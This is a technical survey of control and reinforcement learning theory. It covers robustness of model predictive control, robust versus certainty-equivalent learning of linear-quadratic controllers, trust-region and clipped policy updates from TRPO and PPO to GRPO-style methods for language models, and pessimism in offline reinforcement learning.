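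A soft limit is a penalty in the cost, so the controller may break it if the alternative is worse. This does more than imitate recursive feasibility. If every limit on the state is soft and there is no terminal set, the problem has a solution from any state at all, whatever the disturbance. Plants have therefore kept a solvable problem and given up the assurance that its solution respects the limits. (Input limits stay hard, since no penalty can open a valve beyond its maximum.)

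Some theory also supports the long horizon. Nominal MPC is stable even without a terminal set if the horizon is long enough, but the necessary length depends on the plant, and computing time limits how long the horizon can be in large problems.

People make up for some of the missing worst-case guarantees, since someone on site can retune a controller that performs badly. Samad and colleagues report that an ethylene plant with Honeywell's system either assigns an engineer to it half-time or relies on quarterly visits from Honeywell's staff. The system typically adds $1.5 million to $3 million a year in production, which easily pays for this support.

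Mayne suggested a compromise in which the controller would solve a nominal problem with tightened limits, for example by planning with only half of each permitted range. Finding how much tightening is enough would take heavy computation, but only once, in advance. A user willing to accept a probabilistic guarantee instead of certainty could test the tightening on a random sample of disturbances. Mayne offered the scheme only as evidence that simpler strategies exist.

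### Robustness without designing for it

Theorists have since explained part of the success of nominal MPC. McAllister and Rawlings build on earlier proofs that it is robust to small disturbances even though the plan ignores them. For any ceiling on the best plan's objective value at the start, there is a positive number δ such that, if no disturbance is larger than δ, the problem stays solvable and the best plan's objective value stays below the ceiling. The state then approaches the target to within a distance that depends on the largest disturbance so far.

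Nominal MPC can even cover more starting states than a robust version. In the earlier one-number plant, with a terminal set from −2 to 2, a nominal plan of N steps can move the state by 2 at each step, so it has a solution from any state up to 2 + 2N. A robust plan must allow for a push of 1 in the wrong direction at each step, so it has a solution only up to 2 + N. With five steps, the limits are 12 and 7.

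From a state of 10, the robust controller has no acceptable plan. The nominal controller has one, and it works even if every disturbance opposes it, because the state still moves closer to the target and each new plan starts from the true position. The robust controller would need ten steps to cover the range that nominal MPC covers with five. This small example shows that a worst-case plan can rule out situations that ordinary feedback would handle.

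The theorem, however, requires the model and the costs to be continuous and the stage cost to grow with distance from the target. The inputs must be bounded, and the terminal set must be the only hard limit on the states. That set must come with a suitable terminal cost and a simple controller, as in the basic proof. Controllers in most process plants omit the terminal set, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them. The theorem also doesn't provide a useful value for δ, which could be smaller than the disturbances that occur in a plant.

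The nominal controller also does not guarantee that states stay within their limits. In another example from McAllister and Rawlings, one state must stay between −1 and 1, and the nominal controller treats this limit as soft. Its optimal plan takes that state right to the limit in the first step, so any outward disturbance violates the limit. The controllers that plan for disturbances leave a small buffer. After the first step, all the controllers perform almost equally well. The paper recommends tightened constraints for safety-critical uses and for cases where δ is too small.

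Rawlings and McAllister list robustness to errors in the model itself as an open question. This matters for any comparison with H-infinity and mu methods, whose purpose was to protect against model error.

Planning for disturbances can also make a controller miss its target. Stochastic MPC minimises the average cost over a known distribution of disturbances. McAllister and Rawlings tried it on two connected tanks, with deviations in the second tank's level weighted 200 times as heavily as those in the first. The stochastic controller lowered the level in the first tank to reduce the effect of disturbances on the second, even in a run without disturbances. Its average cost was lower than that of nominal MPC, but it no longer brought the plant to its target.

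Rawlings and McAllister use this result to revisit a 1969 judgement by the control theorist W. M. Wonham. Wonham thought that modelling random disturbances in a feedback design brings only marginal gains unless the disturbances are very large, in which case "the system is useless anyway". Rawlings and McAllister consider this pessimism "entirely justified" if the aim is to hold a plant at a target, but they think an accurate model of the randomness can help considerably if the aim is economic performance.

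### Where worst-case methods lasted

The case for a proof is stronger when nobody can adjust the controller later. Samad and colleagues contrast a chemical reactor, whose controller an engineer can modify on site, with a car or a medical implant, which may have hundreds of thousands of identical copies. Changing the controller in these products means a recall, so manufacturers put much more effort into validation before release.

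Commercial aviation has strict requirements of this kind, yet airliners still fly with gain-scheduled PID loops, whose gains change with the flight condition, rather than robust controllers. One reason is that a new kind of control law would need long and costly verification before it could be certified. Samad and colleagues note that verification in this industry often takes longer than control design. But they also report that engineers use advanced control methods extensively to design and verify these simpler loops.

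The re-entry vehicle example helps explain this division of labour, because worst-case analysis found a dangerous combination of errors that random simulations had missed. Such analysis works on any linear controller, however the engineer arrived at it. It doesn't require the aircraft to carry a complicated control law, and if it fails to prove stability, the engineer can still change the design.

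One airliner, the Airbus A350, uses worst-case theory in another role, to detect faults in its control-surface actuators. It compares the actuators' behaviour with a model and updates the model's parameters during flight with a filter that relies on robust control theory. This method can detect smaller faults earlier than conventional systems do. Without it, Airbus would have had to reinforce the structure, which would have added weight.

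Spacecraft designers have gone further and used robust controllers directly. The European Space Agency's comet probe Rosetta was the first spacecraft with H-infinity control, according to Samad and colleagues. Its designers would have preferred traditional methods, but these could not point and turn the craft well enough with its large, flexible solar panels. After ten years in space, some of the electronics had deteriorated and the controller needed retuning. Engineers patched the flight software with an additional controller designed by structured H-infinity synthesis, and Rosetta completed its mission in 2016.

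In structured synthesis, the engineer chooses the controller's form, which can be as simple as a PID loop, and a computer then searches for the parameter values that give the lowest H-infinity norm. Pierre Apkarian and Dominikus Noll developed well-known algorithms for this search in the 2000s. Structured synthesis avoids the large controllers that standard H-infinity synthesis produces. Like D-K iteration, it can miss the best design, but the small gain test still applies to the controller it finds.

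The agency's Automated Transfer Vehicle, a cargo ship that flew five missions to the International Space Station between 2008 and 2015, also had a robust controller. It docked to within about 2 centimetres, compared with 8 to 9 for the Russian Progress and Soyuz craft. It also had optical sensors that measured distance by the travel time of light, so the controller may not account for all of the difference.

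The largest deployment is in disk drives. Since 2007 Seagate has shipped billions of suspensions, the parts that carry a drive's read and write heads, with mu-synthesis as the main method of feedback control. Seagate developed its own design and analysis tools with university researchers, so it had the expertise that Mayne found process plants lacked. It could also spread the cost of each design over an enormous number of drives.

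## When ignoring model error gives better control

Rawlings and McAllister left open how well nominal MPC tolerates errors in the model itself. Researchers have worked out how much such errors degrade control in a simpler problem, the LQ regulator with a plant that the designer has to estimate from data.

The plant's next state is Ax + Bu + w, where x is the state, u the input and w random noise. A controller's cost is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R set the weights on deviations and inputs, and the aim is to minimize it. A designer who knew A and B could solve a Riccati equation for the best controller, which has the form u = Kx, but this designer has only estimates of A and B, each with an error of at most e. The size of an error is the greatest length it can give a vector of length 1. A controller's excess cost is its cost on the true plant minus the optimal cost.

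Certainty equivalence solves the Riccati equation using the estimated model, as if the model error e were zero. The alternative is to design one controller for all the plants consistent with the data.

### Robust synthesis from a learned model

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proposed a robust method with three steps:

1. Run experiments with random inputs and fit A and B by least squares.
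2. Bound the errors in both estimates, with a stated probability.
3. Find a controller with a low worst-case cost over all plants within those bounds.

The exact worst-case problem in step 3 is computationally intractable, so the method minimises an upper bound instead. This bound uses an H-infinity norm (the highest gain at any frequency) that combines the error bounds with the loop's response to disturbances. If the norm is at most some γ below 1, the true loop is stable by the small gain theorem, and its cost is at most the cost on the estimated plant divided by (1 − γ)².

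The resulting bound on excess cost is linear in e. Let S be (1 + the size of the optimal K) times the H-infinity norm of the optimal loop. If eS is at most 1/5, the excess cost is at most about 10eS times the optimal cost, plus smaller terms. For example, if eS = 0.01, the robust controller costs at most about 10% more than the optimal one.

Step 2 is harder to carry out rigorously. For a plant with three states and three inputs, where the noise and the test inputs have variance 1, the paper's theorem requires at least 119 experiments. With 119, it bounds the error in B by about 11 with 95% confidence, which is vacuous if B has size 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million experiments, partly because the theorem uses only the last step of each one.

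In their tests, Dean and colleagues therefore used the bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model and records how much the estimates vary. Its bounds were typically about twice the true errors. These bounds made the method usable, but the uncertainty set contains the true plant with only approximately the stated probability.

### Why the loss is quadratic

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that once e is small enough, the excess cost of certainty equivalence is at most a constant times e². The argument runs as follows:

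1. An error of e in the plant changes the solution of the Riccati equation by at most a multiple of e.
2. The controller K depends smoothly on that solution, so its error is also at most a multiple of e.
3. The excess cost is proportional to the square of the error in K.

The third step holds because the cost is flat at its optimum, so a small change in the controller hardly affects it. Suppose a plant has one state whose next value is x + u + w, with equal weights on x² and u². If the designer estimates the coefficient of x as 1.1 instead of 1, the certainty-equivalent controller has a cost 1.3% above the optimum. With an estimate of 1.05, the cost is 0.32% above it, so halving the error cuts the excess cost to about a quarter.

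The proof for the robust controller doesn't use this flatness. It compares one controller's cost on the true plant with its cost on the estimated plant, and the two costs can differ by an amount proportional to e. Both results are upper bounds, though, so the robust controller may do better than its linear bound.

### Where the two bounds cross

Suppose the robust bound is 10e and the certainty-equivalence bound is 1000e². These constants are invented to show how the comparison depends on the amount of data. Estimation error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of experiments, so the table uses e = 1/√N.

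| Experiments | Error e | Robust bound | Certainty-equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The bounds cross at e = 0.01. The robust method has the better bound with less data, and certainty equivalence has the better bound with more. The robust bound falls like 1/√N, where N is the number of experiments, while the certainty equivalence bound falls like 1/N. Cutting the bound tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many experiments with the robust method, but only ten times as many with certainty equivalence.

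The proven constants strongly favour the robust method. Let Γ be 1 plus the largest of the sizes of A, B, K and the Riccati solution. The main theorem of Mania and colleagues contains Γ¹⁵, while a similar form of the robust bound contains Γ². If Γ is 3, these factors are about 14 million and 9. Mania and colleagues preferred a short formula to a tight one, but they also state that the model error e must be much smaller before they can guarantee that the certainty-equivalent controller is even stable.

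Simchowitz and Foster later proved a cleaner version in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020). With suitably scaled noise and weights, if the model error e is at most 1/(54p⁵), the excess cost is at most 142p⁸e², where p is the size of the Riccati solution. In the one-state example p is 1.618, so the theorem applies only to errors below about 0.0017. Yet an error of 0.1 in the coefficient of x raised the cost by only 1.3%, so certainty equivalence can work well with errors much larger than the theorem covers.

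The comparison also assumes that more data always reduces e. If the plant is slightly nonlinear or changes over time, the best linear model still has some error that more data can't remove. If that error is above the crossing point, certainty equivalence never gets the better bound. Hard limits cause a different problem, because the cost may not be flat at an optimum that lies on a limit.

### When the estimate is too poor

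A certainty-equivalent controller can fail completely if the model error is large enough. One example is a plant whose next state is 1.01x + u + w, so uncorrected deviations grow by 1% per step. The cost is 0.001x² + u², which weights squared inputs 1,000 times as heavily as squared deviations. The table shows what happens when the designer knows the coefficient of u but underestimates the 1.01.

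| Estimated coefficient | Error | Excess cost, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.005 | 1.7% |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 36% |
| 0.97 | 0.04 | 308% |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | Unlimited (unstable) |

The best controller sets u to −0.042x. A designer who estimates the coefficient as 0.95 expects the plant to settle by itself and so chooses a small input, u = −0.009x. The true state then grows by about 0.1% per step, and the average cost grows without limit. A designer who allowed for an error of 0.06 would have to stabilise every plant with a coefficient from 0.89 to 1.01, and setting u to −0.02x would do that.

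Dean and colleagues tested a three-state plant of this kind, with the same cost weights. Neighbouring states affect each other slightly, so deviations can grow by up to about 2.4% per step. They repeated the procedure 100 times. With 60 experiments of six steps each, certainty equivalence stabilised the true plant in only about 80 repetitions. When it did, it often performed better than the robust controllers.

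The two methods also fail differently. If the uncertainty is too large, the robust method finds no solution, and the designer knows that more data is needed. Certainty equivalence always returns a controller if the estimated plant can be stabilised, but gives no sign that the controller may fail to stabilise the true plant. The designer can check this afterwards with the small gain test or μ, given a bound on the model error.

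Mania and colleagues extended the quadratic bound to LQG control. Their result is consistent with Doyle's proof that LQG has no guaranteed margins, because the bound applies only when the model error is below a level that depends on the plant, and that level can be tiny in Doyle's example.

### Learning while controlling

So far, the designer has collected data first and then chosen a fixed controller. In the online version, the controller keeps learning as it runs. Researchers measure its regret, which is its total cost over T steps minus T times the optimal average cost.

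An online controller adds random noise to its inputs so that it can learn how the plant responds. More noise gives better estimates but raises the cost. If the noise has variance s², the estimation error after T steps is about 1/(s√T), and the noise adds about Ts² to the total cost. Leaving out constants, the regret is then:

- √T/s + Ts² for the robust method, whose excess cost per step is linear in the error. The best choice is s² = T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3).
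- 1/s² + Ts² for certainty equivalence, whose excess cost per step is quadratic in the error. The best choice is s² = T^(−1/2), which gives regret of order √T.

Over a million steps, these orders are 10,000 and 1,000.

The robust result comes from *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2018). In 500 simulated runs, the robust method and three others, including certainty equivalence, had very similar regret. But the certainty-equivalent controller used the robust method's noise schedule, so the runs didn't test the schedule that gives certainty equivalence its better rate.

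In these runs, the robust method also had the lowest long-run cost if the operator stopped the learning and kept the current controller forever. It can handle limits on the state too. But the algorithm in the proof requires knowing constants that describe the true plant's optimal loop, and the simulations gave every method the actual estimation errors instead of bounds on them.

Simchowitz and Foster proved that no algorithm can improve on regret of order √T, which ruled out the growth like a power of log T that some researchers had hoped for. The limit arises because data collected under a near-optimal controller don't reveal some of the errors in its model. Suppose the next state is x + u plus noise and the controller always sets u to −0.6x, so that the next state is 0.4x plus noise. A plant with next state 1.06x + 1.1u plus noise behaves identically under this controller, although its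 best controller is different. To tell the two plants apart, the controller has to depart from −0.6x, and each departure increases regret.

They also proved that certainty equivalence with simple random noise achieves the best possible regret rate, including in how regret grows with the dimensions of the state and input. More sophisticated exploration can therefore improve results only a little on this problem. Simple random exploration works unusually well in linear control. In reinforcement learning problems with a finite table of states, it can need exponentially many steps in the length of the task.

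Like the robust method, the optimal algorithm still has to start from a controller known to stabilise the plant. It keeps using that controller until its estimates are accurate enough to trust, so the √T result does not show that certainty equivalence is safe when little is known about the plant.

### Keeping only the stability guarantee

The robust method of 2017 guarantees stability and a bound on cost. Dean and colleagues also tried a version that guarantees only stability. They fixed γ at 0.999, which still ensures stability for every plant in the set, and otherwise minimised the cost on the estimated plant. On their test plant, these controllers did nearly ten times better than those from the full method, but the researchers could no longer prove how the cost would fall with more data.

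Mania and colleagues explain why this worked. When the estimation error is small, the certainty-equivalent controller already meets the stability requirement, so the restricted search returns practically the same controller and achieves the same quadratic rate. The requirement affects the design only when the error is large, which is when certainty equivalence is dangerous.

*Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (Umenberger and Schön, 2019) presents a learning method built on this idea. The method minimises the cost for the best-guess plant while requiring stability for every plant in a set that contains the true one with a chosen probability, 90% in the paper's example. It also plans its exploration, choosing inputs that reduce uncertainty in the parameters that matter most for control. It is still somewhat conservative, because the small gain test is sufficient but not necessary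 for stability here and can reject safe controllers.

Across 1,000 runs of a simulation with two states, planned exploration gave a lower total cost than random exploration or none. All three versions included the stability requirement, so the experiment measures the value of planning the exploration. It doesn't compare the combined method with plain certainty equivalence or with a design that minimises worst-case cost.

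## From guaranteed policy improvement to clipped updates

Unlike the controllers in the last section, which started from a fitted linear model, most reinforcement learning has no such model to plan with. The learner runs its current policy, estimates which actions did better than usual, changes the policy to favour them, and repeats. A bad update makes the policy worse, and the worse policy then collects the next batch of data. Researchers have proved that a small enough update always improves the policy. The standard reinforcement learning methods for language models were developed from this proof, but its guarantee no longer applies to them.

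### Mixing in a better policy

An action's advantage is how much higher a policy's average return would be if it took that action now and then continued as usual, rather than acting as usual from the start. A learner that knows every advantage exactly can switch to the best action in every state without losing any return. But if its value estimates are wrong by up to e, switching can reduce its return by up to 2γe/(1 − γ), according to a bound cited in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002). Here γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99 and errors of 1% of the highest possible value, the bound allows a loss of almost twice that value, so it guarantees nothing.

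Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, keeps most of the old policy π and mixes in a little of an improved policy π′:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′.

At each step, the new policy acts like π′ with probability α and like π otherwise. The learner has measured advantages only in the states that π visits, and the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. A small α keeps this difference small. The theorem is

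η(π_new) − η(π) ≥ (α / (1 − γ)) × ( A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ).

Here η is the average return, scaled to lie between 0 and the largest possible reward R. A is the average advantage of π′ over the states that π visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of π′'s average advantage in any single state. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so if A is positive, a small enough step is sure to improve the policy.

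Setting α to (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R). If γ = 0.99, R = 1 and A = 0.1, then α is 0.00025. The new policy takes its action from π′ about once in 4,000 steps, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

The premises are demanding because the learner must be able to restart the environment in states drawn from a suitable distribution and must have a procedure that reliably finds an improved π′. The guarantee also covers only the return from those restart states, so the return from the task's actual starting states may not improve at every update.

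Practitioners rarely used the mixing rule. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) called mixtures "unwieldy and restrictive in practice". A mixture of neural networks, for example, would require storing the network from every round. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), there was still no version of the method that worked with function approximation, such as neural networks, and kept the guarantee at every step.

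### A bound for any update

Schulman and colleagues extended the theorem to all new policies, whether or not they are mixtures. Their bound measures change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. Let α now be the largest such distance in any state, and ε the largest advantage of any action. Let L be the old policy's return plus the advantages of the new policy's actions, added up over the states that the old policy visits. The learner can estimate L from old data. Its error comes from using the old policy's states, and a proof can limit that error as follows:

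1. Run both policies with shared random numbers, so that in any state they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α.
2. The old policy's average advantage over itself is zero. The new policy's average advantage in any state is therefore at most 2αε in size.
3. After t steps, the policies have chosen differently at least once with probability at most tα. Only then can they be in different states, so the error at step t is at most 2 × tα × 2αε = 4tα²ε.
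4. Weight these errors by γ^t and add them up. Since the sum of tγ^t is γ/(1 − γ)², the total is at most 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².
5. The squared total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so the largest KL divergence in any state can take the place of α².

The result is

η(new) ≥ L(new) − C × (largest KL divergence of old from new), where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

Here η is the discounted return, without rescaling. The two sides are equal if the policy doesn't change, so any new policy that raises the right-hand side is guaranteed to have a higher return.

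With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is about 39,600. If the action probabilities in every state change by at most α, L can rise by at most 2αε/(1 − γ) = 200α, while the penalty in step 4 is 39,600α². The guaranteed gain can therefore be positive only if α is below about 0.005. This means the new policy may choose a different action from the old one at most about once in every 200 visits to any state.

Schulman and colleagues wrote that the coefficient "leads to prohibitively small steps". Their practical algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), departs from the theorem in three ways:

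- A fixed limit on the KL divergence, 0.01 in their robot experiments, replaces the penalty.
- The limit applies to the average KL divergence over visited states instead of the maximum, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical.
- The algorithm uses estimated advantages, while the proof assumes exact ones.

These changes remove TRPO's guarantee. With the same γ and ε, an average KL divergence of 0.01 would give a penalty of at least 396, while L could rise by at most about 14, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement at that step size. Limiting only the average KL divergence also allows large changes in states that the old policy seldom visits.

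TRPO nevertheless worked well. It learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while an older method with a fixed penalty never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. The researchers could test the maximum-KL version only on a simple pole-balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO. TRPO's results on Atari games were mixed. It almost equalled the best earlier score at Pong, but at Breakout its better version scored 34, while the earlier deep Q-learning method scored 168.

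*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later recovered part of the theory by proving a limit on how far performance can fall in one update with an average-KL constraint, but it did not guarantee that the update would improve performance.

### The clipped objective

TRPO was also relatively complicated, and it didn't work with networks that share parameters between the policy and the value estimates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its constraint with a simpler rule that needs only ordinary gradient steps. Let r be the new probability of a sampled action divided by its old probability, and A the action's estimated advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) maximises the average of

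min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A ),

where the clip function moves any r outside the range to the nearest end. The usual c is 0.2. The table gives some cases for an action whose old probability was 0.50.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio r | r × A | With r clipped | Objective | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Raise the probability further |
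| +2 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| −2 | 0.30 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| −2 | 0.80 | 1.6 | −3.2 | −2.4 | −3.2 | Lower the probability |

Clipping removes the reward for moving the policy further in a direction that looks good, but it keeps the incentive to reverse a change that looks bad, as in the last row.

On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO with c = 0.2 averaged a normalised score of 0.82, against 0.74 for the best version with a KL penalty. With neither a clip nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because one task went very badly. The clipped objective, which Schulman and colleagues described as a pessimistic bound, is a lower bound on the unclipped objective but not on the policy's actual return. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that the usual form of PPO loses the guarantee of improvement.

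PPO doesn't enforce a limit on the ratio either. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so the first gradient step is the same as without clipping. That step can move a ratio far outside the clipping range, and once its term is clipped, the term contributes no gradient to bring the ratio back.

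In tests on a simulated humanoid, PPO's largest probability ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit. The average KL divergence in these runs, which used well-tuned settings, stayed about as low as in TRPO. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) credits a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues with showing that clipping doesn't bound the KL divergence.

*DORA* (2026), which presents a system for training language models, includes a proof that still assumes a bounded ratio, "as enforced in practice by the clipping mechanism". In the humanoid measurements, clipping did not enforce such a bound, although language models may behave differently from simulated robots.

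### How much the clip contributed

Engstrom and colleagues also found nine extras in the standard PPO software that the original paper had barely described or left out. They include rescaled rewards, normalised observations, a particular way of initialising the networks and a learning rate that falls during training. The researchers trained at least 80 agents for each entry in this table of average rewards to separate the effect of the extras from that of the algorithm.

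| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the standard extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with tuned extras, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with PPO-style extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The extras usually mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, and with them TRPO was clearly the better method on the humanoid. Much of PPO's reputed advantage therefore came from software details unrelated to how either method handles the trust region (the set of policies close enough to the old one for L to be reliable).

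PPO without clipping did far better here than in 2017, probably because the researchers retuned everything else. On Walker2d, for instance, the version without clipping used less than a fifth of standard PPO's learning rate and capped the size of the gradient. Updates have to stay small, but methods other than clipping can limit them.

### Long responses and the old bound

A language model's actions are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The most common reinforcement learning methods for these models descend from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes it as PPO without the learned value function. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard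 deviation. If two of eight responses are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and PPO's clip applies to each token's ratio.

The 2015 bound is not useful in this setting because these methods usually don't discount rewards, and the coefficient C is infinite when γ = 1. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that TRPO's theory then allows no policy update.

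A bound based on response length can replace it. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error in the predicted gain is at most 2ξT(T − 1)α², where T is the maximum number of tokens, ξ is the largest reward and α is the largest total variation distance in any context. The predicted gain is at most 2ξTα, so the guaranteed gain can be positive only if α is below 1/(T − 1). For responses of up to 4,096 tokens, this limit is about 0.00024.

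They also proved a version that uses the total change over all the tokens of an average response. The error is at most 4ξ times this total, which is a tighter bound for long responses. But the predicted gain is at most 2ξ times the same total, so this version can show how large a loss could be but can never guarantee an improvement.

### What GRPO's successors changed

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a language model has changed. Qi and colleagues compare two tokens. One rises in probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, which is far outside the clip range although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. The other falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of about 0.81, which PPO with c = 0.2 permits although 19% of the total probability has moved to other tokens.

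Several successors alter the clip for this or related reasons. DAPO (2025) raises the upper limit so that rare tokens can gain probability faster, and drops GRPO's KL penalty towards a reference policy. GSPO (2025) computes one length-adjusted ratio for the whole response. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this matches the reward, which also applies to the whole response. CISPO caps the weight of each token but never blocks an update. Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, blocks updates based on the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio.

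In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with many of these methods. The table gives average scores on four mathematics and four programming benchmarks.

| Method | What limits an update | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each token's ratio | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| CISPO | A cap on each token's weight | 30.5 | 51.3 |
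| DAPO | Each token's ratio, with a higher upper limit | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| GSPO | One ratio per response | 35.1 | 53.7 |
| DPPO | Change in the token's probability | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| Best new version | KL term weighted by the token's old probability | 41.5 | 59.7 |

The choice of rule clearly matters, at least in mathematics. The exact ranking is less certain, because the inventors of the winning method ran the comparison and used only one model. They also prove that updates improve the policy if the largest divergence in any context is small enough. Enforcing that condition, which TRPO had also dropped eleven years earlier, would take too much computation, so the algorithm checks an estimate for each sampled token instead.

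The clip has no effect when the learner makes only one update per batch and computes the old and new probabilities in the same way, because every ratio then equals 1, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) tested this setup with a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles. GRPO collapsed during the 800-step run, while a method that ignores tokens with extreme probabilities remained stable.

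### Attempts to restore the trust region

Qi and colleagues tested whether language models need a trust region when learning rates are already tiny. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it was known to be able to solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. CISPO and a method with no limits collapsed, while DPPO came close to a perfect score.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. Training remained stable when they blocked only the updates that had lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more in a response with a below-average reward. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed. At most 0.5% of updates crossed the 0.5 threshold, so a very small share of extreme changes was mostly responsible for the collapse. A limit on the average change could easily fail to prevent them, which is some practical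 support for using the maximum, as the original theorem does.

In larger tests, on models with up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO was more stable and scored higher than CISPO and GRPO with a raised upper limit. But it is still a heuristic substitute, because it usually estimates the total change from the sampled token alone, which can give too low a figure, and because its threshold is tuned. Even the threshold of 0.5 that prevented collapse in the small test is about 2,000 times the level at which the theorem could guarantee a gain for 4,096 tokens.

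*TROLL* (2025) enforces a limit on policy change more directly. For each token, it replaces the new policy's probabilities with nearby ones whose KL divergence from the old policy is within the limit. Unlike clipping, this keeps some gradient from the tokens it restrains. The limit applies to each token separately, so a bound on the change over a whole response also depends on how the per-token changes add up.

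Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, claim the first non-vacuous improvement guarantees for long responses. Their example has a response of 4,096 tokens, a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 at any token and a maximum reward of 1. The classical bound on the error is then 1,677. Their best bound, which also uses the KL divergence over the whole response, is much smaller, at 8.2, or 4.1 if the total variation distances are small too. Both figures exceed the maximum reward, so the bound is vacuous in this example. Both KL divergences would have to be more than eight times smaller to bring the 8.2 below 1, and the predicted gain would still have to exceed the new bound to guarantee an improvement.

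Li and colleagues' algorithm discards a whole response if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold, and they report stable training on mathematics problems. They object that discarding single tokens leaves the difference between the two policies unchanged, but the same seems to be true of discarding whole responses. The algorithm also checks only the contexts in the sampled responses, while the theorem requires the maximum KL divergence over all contexts. Li and colleagues give an example in which one context has a KL divergence of 1 but occurs with a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so almost any sample would miss it.

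## How pessimism is proved to work in offline reinforcement learning

PPO and its relatives collect new data after every update, so if an action is worse than its estimate, the learner finds out by trying it. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner can't make this correction because it has only past records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Jiang and Xie mention clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as uses. In these uses the environment includes people, who are hard to simulate, and a half-trained policy could harm them.

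### Why the highest estimate is a bad choice

The simplest case is a single decision between several actions with unknown average rewards. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines, and call each action an arm. The obvious rule, called "greedy", is to pick the arm with the highest average reward in the data.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem where the greedy rule fails. The best arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while every other arm gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. Suppose the data contain thousands of trials of the best arm and one trial each of 20 others. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one of the 20 gave a reward of 1, and the greedy rule then picks an arm whose average reward is only 0.25. More trials of the best arm don't help. Rashidinejad and colleagues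 proved that for any dataset size of at least 500 records, there is a problem where the greedy rule's reward is on average almost 0.3 below the best arm's, even though the best arm supplies more than 90% of the data.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the cause "spurious correlation". Each arm's average is an unbiased estimate, so the errors would cancel out over many data sets if the learner chose an arm without looking at the data. But the greedy rule chooses the arm with the highest estimate, which favours arms with large positive errors.

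### Lower confidence bounds

A pessimistic learner compares lower bounds instead of estimates. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of n independent trials is off by more than w with probability at most 2exp(−2nw²). With K arms, a half-width of

w = √( ln(2K/d) / (2n) )

makes this probability d/K for each arm, so all K intervals contain the true averages with probability at least 1 − d. The table uses K = 3 and d = 0.1.

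| | Trials | Average reward | Half-width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Arm 2 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Arm 3 | 100 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

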